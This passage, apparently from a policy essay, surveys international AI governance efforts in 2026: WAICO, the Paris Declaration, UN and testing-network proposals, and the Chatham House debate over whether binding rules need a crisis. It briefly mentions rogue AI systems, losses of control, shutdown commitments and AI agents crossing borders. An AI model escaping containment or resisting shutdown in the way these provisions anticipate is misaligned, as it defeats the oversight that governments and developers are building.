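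McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, raises a different problem. The UN encourages poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, but most of them would have to rely on a few large companies for computing power and advice. This dependence would make it harder for their governments to regulate those companies.

The public testing institutes have their own association, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking it to the UN panel so that countries can agree on what to measure and how. Common tests would spare developers from repeating similar evaluations in every country. However, the network has only the access its members can obtain, and the White House showed in September that it could keep new American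 models from even the best-funded of them.

China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil were among the founders, and the number of signatories has since grown to 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (in Russian). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the founders, but argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without any formal authority. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing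 body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). The training may win China influence over AI policy in those countries, but it will not provide information about the safety of Chinese frontier models.

A French-led declaration in November came closer to dealing with frontier risks. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the signatories promised to warn one another of serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and to build a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Companies also agreed to some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

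OpenAI and Anthropic signed the international declaration on AI safety and security, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow up on it.

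In their letter, the 400 scientists call for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That is doubtful, because the Act may not cover tests before release and does not apply to models not offered in Europe.

Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree on a single set of global standards for frontier AI, with Britain as an "honest broker". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* predicts friction with Trump, who has said he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

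### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House doubt that binding global rules will emerge under present conditions. The United States has little reason to restrict its own companies by treaty when it could do so by domestic law. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights. Most other countries care more about getting access to AI than about controlling it. The group concludes that rapid progress may become possible only once a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too serious.

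They point to the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which led to international agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Basel III banking rules. Their counterexample is COVID-19, when governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another, experts became political targets, and the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate a response. They infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers, its cause is clear, people trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

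The Hugging Face attack met few of these conditions. Its cause became fairly clear, but the main victim was one company, and no international institution was ready to take charge. The White House accord and the Paris declaration followed in the months afterwards, and an American-Chinese dialogue on AI was announced on 26 September, but none of these created a binding international rule. This fits the view that only a larger shock would lead to one, though it also suggests that governments will start talking after a much smaller shock.

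Mengesha rejects waiting for a disaster as a strategy, though he does not address the Chatham House paper directly. Nuclear and health authorities learned to coordinate over decades of accidents and outbreaks. The first serious accident with frontier AI could be far worse and leave less time to respond, so he wants companies and governments to exchange plans beforehand. He agrees that a global treaty is unrealistic for now, but thinks useful coordination can begin in one country or between two.

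The historical evidence is also less one-sided than the Chatham House argument suggests. Finlay notes that governments founded the UN's civil aviation agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves describe how American officials drafted limits on certain refrigerant gases years before countries adopted them in 2016 in the Kigali Amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In their account, the breakthrough came from political alignment, not from a sudden disaster. A change of government in Washington or Beijing might make a similar breakthrough possible for AI.

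Relying on a crisis to bring about agreement is also dangerous. If the crisis began with an engineered pathogen or the theft of a model's weights, the agreement that followed could not undo the damage. Frightened governments may write bad rules. Wilkinson and colleagues say that they do not want a crisis and that past crises have not reliably produced good governance.

They therefore agree with Mengesha on much of the preparation. They want draft treaties that governments can adopt quickly, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, formal emergency roles for the testing institutes, ways to shut models down, and direct lines between governments like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. The draft treaties are the weak point, because governments would first have to settle the main obligations, and disagreement over those already blocks a treaty. A short agreement to notify one another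 when an AI agent crosses a border would be easier to draft, since nobody would have to reveal model weights or stop a release.
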